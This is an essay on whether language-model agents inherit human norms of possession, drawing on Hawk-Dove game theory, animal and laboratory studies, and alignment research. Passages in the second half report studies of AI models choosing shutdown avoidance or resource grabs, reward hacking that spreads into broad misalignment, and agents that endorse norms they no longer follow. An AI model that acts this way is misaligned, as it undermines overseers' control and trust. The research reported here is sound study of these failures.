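# Do Language-Model Agents Inherit Human Norms of Possession?

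## How can respect for possession arise without being taught?

Respect for possession is the habit of leaving alone what someone else already holds. People show it when they walk past an occupied seat, and many animals show it without law or language. Biologists and economists have analysed it since the 1970s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because software agents that act on their own can need the same file, budget or machine at the same time, and one will often have got there first.

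Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* occupy hilltops in California, where unmated females go to mate, and there are more males than hilltops. When a strange male arrives, the occupier challenges him and the newcomer leaves without a long fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe an experiment in which a biologist named Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark in between. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day. They fought at length and did physical damage before one withdrew. Each had been the occupier, so neither gave way quickly as a newcomer would.

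The butterflies give way to a possessor without being taught to. An explanation has to show how such restraint starts among self-interested animals and why it favours the possessor over the challenger. An AI agent may have picked up the same behaviour more directly, from training on an enormous amount of human writing in which property and theft are everyday matters.

*Possession* means having physical or practical control of a thing, with or without a right to it. *Ownership* is a recognised right to use, control and transfer a thing, and it can outlast possession. A cyclist who lends out a bicycle still owns it while the borrower possesses it. A *possession cue* is any observable fact, such as who arrived first, that marks one party as the holder. A *norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. A *convention* is one of several self-enforcing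 patterns of behaviour that a group could have settled on, such as driving on the left. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) notes that even British motorists who are willing to drive drunk usually keep left. They risk a heavy penalty by driving drunk, but they have a reason to keep left even without police, because driving on the right would put them in the path of oncoming traffic.

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then uses examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves. In *reinforcement learning*, a common post-training method, a grading procedure assigns rewards to the model's behaviour, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A *language-model agent* is a language model that chooses actions in an environment, often with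 tools and memory. An *inherited norm* is a pattern of restraint that such an agent already has from its training when it joins other agents.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The Hawk-Dove game is the standard model of a contest over a single thing. Two players compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses to fight (Hawk) or yield (Dove). If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves split the prize or settle it by an even chance, so each averages V/2. Two Hawks fight until one is hurt. Each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2.

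Suppose the prize (V) is worth 4 points and an injury (C) takes away 6. Two Hawks then average −1 each, a Hawk takes 4 from a Dove, and two Doves average 2 each. Fighting earns more than yielding when nearly everyone yields, but less when nearly everyone fights. The population settles where both strategies earn the same, which happens when players fight with probability V/C, here two-thirds. A Hawk then averages (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 4), or about 0.67, and a Dove averages the same, 1/3 × 2. Fights break out in four of every nine meetings, and the injuries cancel out most of the prize's value.

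Suppose that both players can see which one arrived first. Arriving first makes a player no stronger and the prize no more valuable to it, and each player arrives first in half of its contests. Maynard Smith and Parker call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. They doubt that any real difference is completely unrelated to strength or value, but some cases come close. In one experiment they describe, the primatologist Hans Kummer left a male and a female hamadryas baboon together for 15 minutes while another male watched. When the second male was let in, he avoided conflict with the first. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the male who was there first kept possession. Since each male won when he was there first, a difference in strength is very unlikely to explain the results.

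Once players can tell the roles apart, two further strategies become possible. A Bourgeois player fights when it is the holder and yields when it is the intruder. An anti-Bourgeois player does the reverse.

In a population made up almost entirely of Bourgeois players, the holder keeps the prize and the intruder walks away when two of them meet, so each gets 4 half the time and nothing the other half, and averages 2. An invading Hawk averages only 1.5, because half its opponents are holders, who fight back (−1), and half are intruders, who yield (4). A Dove averages 1, because it gets nothing from holders and half the prize (2) from intruders. The anti-Bourgeois player does worst, with an average of 0.5. It gets 2 as a holder, because both players yield, and −1 as an intruder, because both fight.

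Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, give general formulas for all sixteen pairings. With V = 4, C = 6 and no cost of sharing, the average payoff to the player named at the left is:

| Player | against Hawk | against Bourgeois | against anti-Bourgeois | against Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
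| Anti-Bourgeois | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can do better. If E(J, I) is the payoff to J against I, then strategy I is stable when, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and I does better against J than J does against itself. Bourgeois meets the first condition because it earns 2 against itself, while the alternatives earn 1.5, 1 and 0.5 against it.

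The result depends on how dangerous fighting is. A Hawk among Bourgeois players averages (3V − C)/4, while a Bourgeois player averages V/2, which is larger only when C, the loss from an injury, exceeds V, the value of the prize. If the prize rises to 8 while the loss from an injury stays at 6, the Hawk earns 4.5 against the Bourgeois player's 4, and respect for holders collapses. Players in this model defer to holders to avoid fights that risk a loss greater than the prize, not because they respect possession itself, and they use possession to settle which of them backs down.

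Respect for possession can also spread in a population that ignores who holds what. A lone Bourgeois player among role-blind players, who fight two-thirds of the time, earns the same 0.67 as everyone else. But when two Bourgeois players meet, they get 2 each, while a role-blind player who meets a Bourgeois player averages only 1.33. A small cluster of Bourgeois players therefore has an advantage, which increases as the cluster grows. Respect can spread this way without any player understanding the rule.

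The difficulty is that the reverse rule, under which the holder always hands the thing over, prevents fights just as well under the same condition on V and C. In the anti-Bourgeois column of the table, each member of the population again averages 2, an invading Hawk again gets 1.5 and a Dove 1, but a Bourgeois invader now gets 0.5. The reverse rule can also spread from a small cluster in the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests with an uncorrelated asymmetry typically have two stable rules of this kind. The payoffs therefore explain why a population should settle on some rule, but not why the rule should be that holders win.

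### Why holders usually win

In nature, respect for possession is far more common than the opposite rule, in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat. Holders have the advantage in animals from sea urchins to mammals. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) knew of only two species that follow the opposite rule, a social spider and a fish, the goldeye, observed in captivity. As they point out, the bare model would work equally well if the player facing the sun always gave way, so something must be missing from it.

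David Hume described the human version in the eighteenth century. He thought it was in each person's interest "to leave another in the possession of his goods" provided that the other did the same, and that ideas of property and justice came after this mutual restraint had settled in. Sugden recast the idea in terms of the Hawk-Dove game, replacing natural selection with learning and offspring with personal benefit. Crawford (2022), who quotes Sugden's conclusion that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it", applies the idea to the best cinema seats, the shaded part of a footpath on a hot day and the attention of a busy chemist. No court would hear a claim over any of these, and no one designed the rules for them, but the rules keep people from quarrelling.

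Hume and Sugden supplement the payoffs with a reason for people to settle on the same cue. Who holds a thing is usually plain to both parties, and each can expect the other to have noticed, so possession is easy to coordinate on. But its prominence alone does not determine who should give way, since the rule "the holder gives way" uses the same cue. Hume's phrasing hints at a reason to favor the holder. He wrote of people acquiring stability in their possessions, and the reverse rule provides none, because whoever takes a thing must surrender it to the next comer. Maynard Smith later made the same point about animals, in an argument known as infinite regress. If owners always gave way, they would spend their lives moving on and have no time to breed.

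Maynard Smith and Parker's original answer was that an owner usually has more to lose than a stranger, for example because it has explored the territory and built a nest there. They applied this to contests of endurance, in which the player who persists longer wins. Both "holders win" and the reverse rule are stable once established, but a population that starts by ignoring the difference in value can evolve only towards "holders win".

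The same thing happens in the Hawk-Dove game. If the prize is worth 5 to the holder and 3 to the intruder, and the injury cost stays at 6, role-blind players still fight two-thirds of the time and average 0.67. A rare Bourgeois player among them now averages 0.92, because it fights when it has more to gain and yields when it has less. A rare anti-Bourgeois player averages 0.42 and dies out. But if everyone already played anti-Bourgeois, the rule would survive, because its members would average 1.5 and the best invader, a Hawk, only 1.25. A small difference in value therefore determines which rule a naive population will reach, even though both rules remain stable.

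This answer is plausible for nests but less so for a hilltop that a butterfly took an hour ago. Researchers have long disputed how much of the holder's advantage comes from such hidden differences. Strong animals, for example, may win territories and so turn up more often as owners. Kokko and colleagues discuss a careful experiment by Kemp and Wiklund on the speckled wood butterfly, long a textbook case of pure convention. The experiment found evidence that the more aggressive males tend to end up as residents.

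Kokko and colleagues then asked whether the convention could arise without any such difference. In their model, an animal with no territory, a "floater", can challenge an owner or wait for one to die, and fights kill some of the losers. When floaters grow more aggressive, more of them die, so the survivors face less competition for vacancies and waiting becomes a better option. Owners then face fewer challenges, which makes a territory more valuable and more worth defending. Aggression therefore tends to limit itself among floaters and reinforce itself among owners, even though neither side has an advantage in a fight.

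They drew 1,000 random sets of death rates, fighting risks and encounter rates, and started each population with everyone always fighting. In 592 cases, the population evolved full respect for owners or partial respect, in which owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them. In 398, it kept fighting. The reverse rule took over in the other 10, where owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters. Letting some animals be stronger than others changed the result only in degree. In one comparison, intruders then challenged owners in about 23 per cent of encounters instead of 40.

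This is the best available account of how respect for holders could have evolved in animals that had none. But it shows only where evolution tends to go from one starting point, because the reverse rule is also stable in the model wherever full respect is. The mechanism also depends on death and breeding. Software agents that compete for a file do not die in the attempt and leave a vacancy, so something else must push them towards one rule or the other.

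Uncertainty about ownership may be a more general explanation. The basic game assumes that both players know who the owner is, but an owner may wander off and return to find another in its place. Maynard Smith and Parker expected fights in such cases, since both parties may take themselves for the owner, as Gilbert's butterflies did. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) modelled intruders who sometimes believe that they are owners. This confusion widened the range of conditions under which Bourgeois behaviour is stable, both in a single contest and in repeated ones. Earlier work on the repeated game had needed to assume that owners were more likely to win fights, but allowing for mistakes about ownership made that assumption unnecessary. The researchers noted, however, that such mistakes do not appear to explain fully why the reverse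 rule is so rare.

*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* studies the game on networks, where agents interact with those they are linked to rather than with random others. In most cases, its models favour the reverse rule. So the outcome depends on who meets whom as well as on how damaging a fight is.

Together, the models firmly support the claim that agents who meet repeatedly over things not worth fighting for can be expected to find some rule for avoiding fights. They give weaker support to the claim that this rule will protect the holder. That result requires added assumptions about value, mortality, error or the pattern of meetings, and it can fail under different assumptions.

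### A laboratory test with people

Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti studied the question in an experiment with people. Economists had run Hawk-Dove games in the lab before, but as far as the three researchers knew, none had used possession itself as the cue. They recruited 474 people, most of them students at LUISS Guido Carli University in Rome, and put them in groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, a computer randomly paired people within each group, and each pair contested 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both fought, each lost 25 tokens. If one fought and the other yielded, the fighter took all 50. If both yielded, each got 15, because the researchers charged a small cost for sharing. The instructions called the two choices A and B and never used the words "property" or "possession".

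The experiment had five versions, which differed in how the two players were set apart before each contest. In *Gift*, the computer gave the tokens to one player at random. In *Labor*, the tokens went to whoever positioned more on-screen sliders correctly in one minute, and in *Treasure Trove*, to whoever first found and registered a code hidden behind one of 25 squares. In the other two versions, neither player got the tokens in advance. *Lucky Red* randomly labelled one player red and the other blue. In *Master Red*, players did the same treasure hunt as in *Treasure Trove*, but the winner got a colour instead of the tokens.

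In every version, holding the tokens or wearing a colour did not affect the payoffs. According to the theory, all five cues should therefore have worked equally well, and some groups should have settled on one rule and others on its reverse. With these payoffs, players who ignored the cue would fight with probability 7/12 and earn an average of 6.25 tokens a round (the paper gives 7.5), compared with 25 under either convention.

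Possession led to coordination, with holders fighting more often than intruders in all three possession versions. Individual pairs sometimes settled on the reverse rule, but overall behaviour did not in any of these versions. Only one of the 15 Lucky Red groups, which used random colours, showed a clear pattern of coordination. The estimates below compare each version with Labor. A positive number means the behaviour was more common than in Labor, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

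| Version | Holder fights | Pairs follow "holder wins" | Pairs follow the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure Trove | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Master Red | −0.27* | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Gift | −0.36* | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| Lucky Red | −0.43* | −0.64* | 1.71* |

These are coefficients from logistic regressions, so they rank the versions but do not translate directly into percentages. For the two colour versions, the researchers had to define the "holder". In Master Red, it was the winner of the hunt. In Lucky Red, it was whichever colour had more often fought while the other yielded in that group's first ten rounds. Random colours still came last, even though this definition should have made them look more orderly than they were.

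Earning the tokens also mattered. Holders defended them most readily in Labor and Treasure Trove, and noticeably less when the tokens were a gift. In Master Red, no one held anything, but a colour won in a hunt produced nearly as much coordination as the possession versions did. This suggests that earning the better position accounts for part of the effect, even without possession. Work and first arrival are also old grounds for claiming ownership, found in Locke and Grotius among others, and people may simply have recognised them.

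The experiment's design rules out most of the explanations used for animals. Holders had no advantage in a fight, the tokens were worth the same money to both players, and the outcomes did not affect survival or reproduction. The remaining explanations concern the players themselves. They may have valued the tokens more because they held them, had an inborn sense that holders are entitled to keep what they hold, or learned the rule long before the experiment. Fabbri and colleagues concede that possession "may be culturally loaded" in a way that colours are not, and that upbringing could have disposed their students to coordinate on it. They cite studies of young children as a sign that the disposition is partly innate, but they do not claim that their experiment can separate nature from nurture.

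On either reading, the students probably did not work the rule out from the payoffs. Nearly all of the groups failed to build a convention from random colours within 30 rounds, but students coordinated when the cue was one that people already treat as giving a claim. More rounds might have led to a convention based on colour, but the difference is hard to explain if the contests alone produced the rule.

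Agents that leave each other's holdings alone may therefore have developed the norm through repeated contests, or they may have brought it with them. The evidence so far concerns possession itself, but it comes from animals, equations and students. A language model has never guarded a hilltop or earned a token by moving sliders, but it has been trained on a great deal of text by people like those students. It could therefore play Bourgeois in its first contest, before any convention had time to form.

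## How could training text pass on human property norms?

During pretraining, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 0.8, the loss is about 0.22, and if it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the loss slightly smaller. This process repeats billions of times.

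Learning property norms helps a model predict text because these norms affect what people do and what they write about each other. Suppose a woman in a story carries her coffee to a café table and finds a stranger's coat over the chair. She will probably look for another table or ask whether the seat is free. If she moves the coat and sits down, the stranger will probably object when he comes back, and she will apologise or argue that a coat cannot reserve a table. To predict these continuations well, a model has to track who holds what, who arrived first and who gave permission. The same regularities appear in novels, court reports and advice columns, so a model that captures them lowers its loss on all of these.

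A developer might prompt a model to manage jobs on a shared computer, where the processor it needs is already running another agent's job. The model chooses its action the same way it continues a story, by generating likely tokens. If people who write about shared equipment mostly describe considerate colleagues who wait or ask, the model will tend to wait or ask too, even though it has never had anything stolen.

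Pretraining also teaches a model how thieves behave, because predicting the text of a heist novel includes predicting that the characters will take the diamonds. The model can therefore produce a range of conduct, and the prompt influences which conduct appears. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term *alignment prior* for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a role. A base model would have a similar prior about property, which might differ depending on whether the prompt casts it as a librarian, a bailiff or an AI assistant.

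A model may also know a property norm without acting on it. Here, a model knows the norm if it can say who owns a thing and whether taking it would be wrong. It acts on the norm if it leaves the thing alone even when it would benefit from taking it. Anagnou and Salge (2026, *In Search of Machine Normativity*) warn that agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before, so they want researchers to measure norms by what agents do.

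### Post-training and the developers' written rules

Post-training is the second channel. A developer can train the model to imitate examples of good responses, such as one in which an agent finds an unfamiliar folder and asks whose it is before deleting it. The developer can also have raters compare pairs of responses and train the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters consistently favour responses in which the agent asks first, the model asks more often, even if no one stated a rule. Some developers also state rules and train their models to follow them.

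On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its published rules, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and the update added a default on social norms. These norms surely include leaving other people's things alone.

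An earlier version, dated October 2025, went into more detail (OpenAI, 2025). An agent had to work within an agreed scope, which set the goals it could pursue, the money, data or access it could use, and when it had to stop for approval. Any agents it delegated work to had to keep to the same scope. The agent could not acquire resources without explicit authorisation, or accumulate computing power, data or credentials for their own sake. It was to prefer methods that caused little disruption to users and non-users. A section on creators' rights gave the example of a library assistant that declines to print a whole book, even though the developer has said it may.

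In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. It also requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. But OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which no user or developer can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

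These rules protect other people's things mainly by requiring authorisation. If a user never gave an agent access to a colleague's folder, the agent must stay out, regardless of who is using it. Usually this leads to the same restraint as respect for possession would. But two agents may both have permission to use a processor when one of them is already running a job there, and permission then doesn't determine which should give way. The preference for little disruption favours the agent already there, as would a social norm of first come, first served. A model would have to draw on what it learned from human writing to know what that norm requires.

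Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue, with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Training for character probably relies more on pretraining than training on rules does, because the model must already associate a decent character with particular conduct, such as returning what one borrows.

Both documents describe what a developer is aiming for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A written rule is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave, and an agent that follows the rule may have had the habit before the rule was written.

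### Stakes that a model brings with it

Anagnou and Salge offer a way to describe what a model carries over from its training. They start from the idea of a *stake*, anything an agent acts as if it cares about. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. This definition does not depend on feelings or motives, so it applies to people, animals and software.

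A prompt can give an agent something to gain or lose. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), pairs of language-model agents each chose a name for an object. The prompt offered 100 points if the names matched, set a penalty of 50 if they did not, and told each agent to maximise its points. Such a stake lasts only while the prompt is in the model's context. The experiment can therefore show how agents pursue a goal they are given, but it provides little evidence about the goals they already have.

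Other stakes are in the model's weights and persist across prompts. Anagnou and Salge call these *emulated stakes*, because a language model has no body or life to protect and only acts as though something mattered to it. They can come from pretraining or fine-tuning, usually without anyone intending it. For example, a prompt might award one point for each sack of grain and set no penalty for taking a neighbour's unguarded sacks. An agent that still leaves those sacks alone is behaving as if something besides points were at stake, perhaps its standing with the neighbour.

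Many real instructions fall between the two kinds. A company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" without attaching a score, but the agent also tends to help the supplier's agent. How it balances these aims depends largely on its training. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing how agents behave under such open-ended instructions with how they behave under explicit payoffs, to reveal the emulated stake.

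Their main example is conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave up correct answers to agree with a unanimously wrong group. Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment to language models. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a dialogue in which every earlier participant gave the same wrong answer, and asked it to answer last. Each trial used a fresh prompt. In many cases the model switched to the group's answer, more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

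Anagnou and Salge's prompt offered no reward for agreement and contained an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. They also compared base models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Tuning sharply reduced conformity in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models but changed it only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. They trace the tendency to pretraining because base models already showed it and tuning weakened it.

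People may follow a group because they think it is probably right or because they want its approval. The factual questions could not separate these motives. To separate them, Bito and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated meetings and asked them to vote on questions with no correct answer. Models agreed with the others more often when told that the others had extra information, as expected if they were using the group as evidence. But they also agreed more often when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this social conformity.

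The other participants in Zhu's dialogue were lines of text, which could not reward agreement or punish dissent. Human communities had done both, and people had written about it. Anagnou and Salge therefore call the model's conformity an *emulated regularity*, meaning a human regularity that a model reproduces without the social pressure that once upheld it. They compare this to software that emulates another system. A child may also pick up a custom that people no longer enforce, but the child, unlike the model, belongs to the community that once upheld it, and that community can still object.

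Respect for possession could be an emulated regularity in the same sense. When someone takes another person's goods, the owner complains, neighbours gossip and courts order the goods returned. An agent that left another's file alone in its first contest would be copying behaviour that these pressures produced in people, without having faced them itself. Anagnou and Salge point out that a model inherits human behaviour without the selection pressures that gave the behaviour its function, so the behaviour may not suit the model's situation. For example, an agent might give way to a holder even where a fight could do it no harm, which a self-interested player in the Hawk-Dove game would not do. If agents could then reward or punish each other, they might develop a norm of their own from the inherited one, and Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether that has happened.

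One could object that a habit learned in fine-tuning would be a socially maintained norm like any other, because human raters reward the responses they like, much as a community rewards good manners. Anagnou and Salge accept that fine-tuning is social maintenance, but of a special kind. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for sitting uses an appetite the dog already has, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model also supplies the reward it is to seek. Once the model is in use, that reward is gone, and the model is left with a habit that its new community has not maintained. The other agents can maintain the habit only if the model responds to their reactions. When several agents learn by reinforcement together, each can affect the others' rewards, so real social maintenance can occur during training.

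This reply works best for a model that a developer trains once and then releases. A developer who keeps retraining the model on complaints about deployed agents is still enforcing the norm, even though the other agents are not.

The conformity experiments provide good evidence that a model can pick up a social habit from pretraining without anyone asking for it, but they are only an analogy for possession. A model might also recognise an experiment from its training text, a problem Anagnou and Salge raise about a different simulation, based on a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. This could happen in possession experiments too, because biologists and economists have written about the Bourgeois strategy since the 1970s. An agent that defers to the holder may have learned to do so from text about how people behave in places like cafés, or it may be reproducing the strategy from the academic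 literature.

### Experiments that change the training text

Comparing base and tuned models can suggest where a habit came from, but a stronger test is to train several models that differ only in their training text. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion more in *midtraining*, a late stage that uses more carefully selected text. One version had the ordinary text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

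The researchers then gave each base model short scenarios and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between two actions. The bad option always offered some practical advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
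|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents had not described. The second row may matter more for property. With most of the AI text removed, the model still chose the good option 69 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of that preference probably came from text about people, though the filter may have missed some AI text, and the good options may have been easier to spot from their wording.

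The effect of the added text partly survived post-training, in which all four models were trained on the same set of about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time in the first set of questions, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked almost as well as spreading them throughout.

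After post-training, the model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model can clearly represent. But when the researchers added such stories only late in base training, the harm persisted after post-training. The number of thefts in an agent's training text therefore does not by itself predict the agent's honesty.

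These models were small by current standards, chose between written options, and had not gone through reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a similar approach to instilling compassion for animals, and the worry there is that later training could erase the values a model picks up in midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that very little contrary training can do this.

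The researchers invented a world of trading ships in which a model had to decide which crew to send on a voyage. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 decisions in which both approaches led to the same choice. When they tested cases where the approaches conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, even though the crew the charter required cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

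They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. The experiment had deliberately created a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it. Under reinforcement learning, the charter documents made even less difference. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still picked the more profitable crew.

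In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 per cent if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses. If property norms work the same way, agents might apply them less reliably when competing over processor time or database access, because people have written many scenes about seats and borrowed tools but far fewer about goods like these.

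Human property norms may still be more durable than the charter. Baines and colleagues chose a fictional world so that nothing in the models' earlier training would interfere, whereas property appears throughout ordinary pretraining text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides some indirect support. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task as intended. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they already associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then spoke of it more favourably. But the models still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning taught them to cheat. The new documents had not undone the older association, and the association between taking and wrongdoing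 may be at least as old and widespread.

None of these experiments concerns property. Removing property from the training text would be very hard because almost everything people write involves possession or exchange. By comparison, the filter Tice and colleagues used to find text about AI caught only about 9 per cent of their pretraining data. Adding text is more practical. Researchers could write documents about an invented society in which the holder of an object always gives it up to a newcomer, include them late in base training and put the model through ordinary post-training. If the resulting agents handed over a file to whichever agent arrived second, while otherwise identical agents trained without the documents kept it, the documents would have passed on a property norm.

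## Do language models judge ownership as people do?

If a language model has absorbed human property norms, it should judge who owns what much as people do. It should respond to the same facts, such as who had a thing first and who made it, and reach similar answers when those facts favour different people. Psychologists have identified many of these facts, and in 2026 a research team compared people with 24 models on 42 disputes. This evidence concerns ownership, though several of the disputes depend on who has possession.

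### The rules people use

Friedman and Neary propose in *First Possession Beyond the Law* that people start by assuming that the first person they know to have possessed an object is its owner. A woman who sees a boy carrying a kite assumes it is his, and will probably still think so after another boy snatches it. The Bourgeois strategy from game theory would protect the snatcher because he now holds the kite. The two rules therefore agree only until someone takes an object against its owner's will.

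People also have to judge what counts as taking possession. Suppose Anna is trying to catch a butterfly, and Beth sees this but catches it herself. Friedman notes in *Ownership and Willingness to Compete for Resources* (2023) that adults, children and courts usually treat Beth as the owner. But people don't always judge the person who ends up holding a thing to be its owner. In *How you get it matters*, Li and Dong (2023) describe an experiment in which people favoured a man who deliberately knocked a pineapple out of a tree over the man who later picked it up off the ground.

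Working on an object can override someone's earlier claim to it. Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010), in *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer*, had an experimenter and a participant borrow clay objects from each other and mould them into new ones. The participants, preschool children and adults, were more likely to say an object had changed owners if the borrower had remoulded it than if the borrower had only held it.

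How the maker got the material also matters. Li and Dong gave 148 Chinese students stories in which, for example, one man turns another's plastic cup into a sound box. The students tended to say that the sound box belonged to the cup's owner if the man had stolen, borrowed or simply taken the cup, but not if he had found it after the owner lost it. The value he added made less difference. On a scale from 0 to 3, support for the original owner averaged 2.43 when the work raised the object's price from 10 yuan to 11, and 2.23 when it raised it to 10,000.

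Other rules let people infer ownership without knowing an object's history. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* cites evidence that three-year-olds think a toy belongs to whoever gives others permission to play with it. People also tend to assume that a landowner owns the things on the land, even things the landowner has never noticed. In *Ownership Dilemmas*, DeScioli, Karpoff and De Freitas (2017) asked people about objects found on someone else's land. People sided with the finder more often in a public space than in a private one. The study found no sign that it mattered whether the object lay above or below ground.

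People judge whether ownership has passed to someone new by looking for signs of what the previous holder intended. Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, wrote a story in which Hans takes a newspaper that another train passenger has left on a seat. In one version, the passenger has got off the train. In the other, he has only stood up, and his belongings are still there. Two similar stories concerned strawberries in an office kitchen and a book in a shop. Across the three stories, when the signs suggested that the previous holder had finished with the item, 70 per cent of readers said that the taker now owned it. When the signs did not suggest this, 38 per cent said that the taker owned it and 70 per cent said that taking it was wrong, so at least 13 of these 155 readers must have thought both.

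Recognition by others also strengthens a claim. In *Social Validation Influences Individuals' Judgments about Ownership*, Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018) asked adults about one person who discovers a habitable place, such as a cave, and another who later lives in it without knowing of the discovery. Only 18 per cent favoured the discoverer when nobody had witnessed the discovery, compared with 46 per cent when many people had. Merely telling many people about the discovery made no significant difference. If the occupier knew about the discovery before moving in, 69 per cent sided with the discoverer.

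These rules can conflict, and people differ in how they resolve the conflicts. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) asked 120 American adults about simple events in which an object might pass from one person to another. The participants agreed about some events but were sharply divided over others. Another 120 people, asked what others would think, overestimated how much people agreed.

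The disagreements suggested at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one centred on intentions and the other on physical possession. If Anna puts a scarf on a bench for Ben and he has not yet picked it up, someone who relies on intentions may say the scarf is already Ben's, whereas someone who relies on possession may say it will be his when he takes it. In two further experiments, people's views about who owned an object predicted what they thought each party could do with it, such as use or destroy it. This held even when the researchers did not mention ownership.

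Language models are trained on text by people who hold different theories of ownership. A model might have learned one of these theories or a mixture, or its answers might vary with the prompt.

### People and models on the same disputes

Some developers already rely on language models to judge ownership. In *Whose Is This?* (2026), a language model scores how likely each user is to own an object, based on who has used it, where it is and what is near it. A system like this can work well on ordinary mugs but still misjudge cases where two people have good claims to the same thing.

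Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, studied claims of that kind with their Competing Ownership Attribution Task. They wrote 42 short disputes with two to four claimants each. The disputes concern found objects, unauthorised sales, failed gifts, long-term use or care, objects made from someone else's materials, and the property of groups that have split up. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants, giving more to those with stronger claims. A 60–40 split meant that both claimants had a claim, not that one had a 60 per cent chance of being the sole owner.

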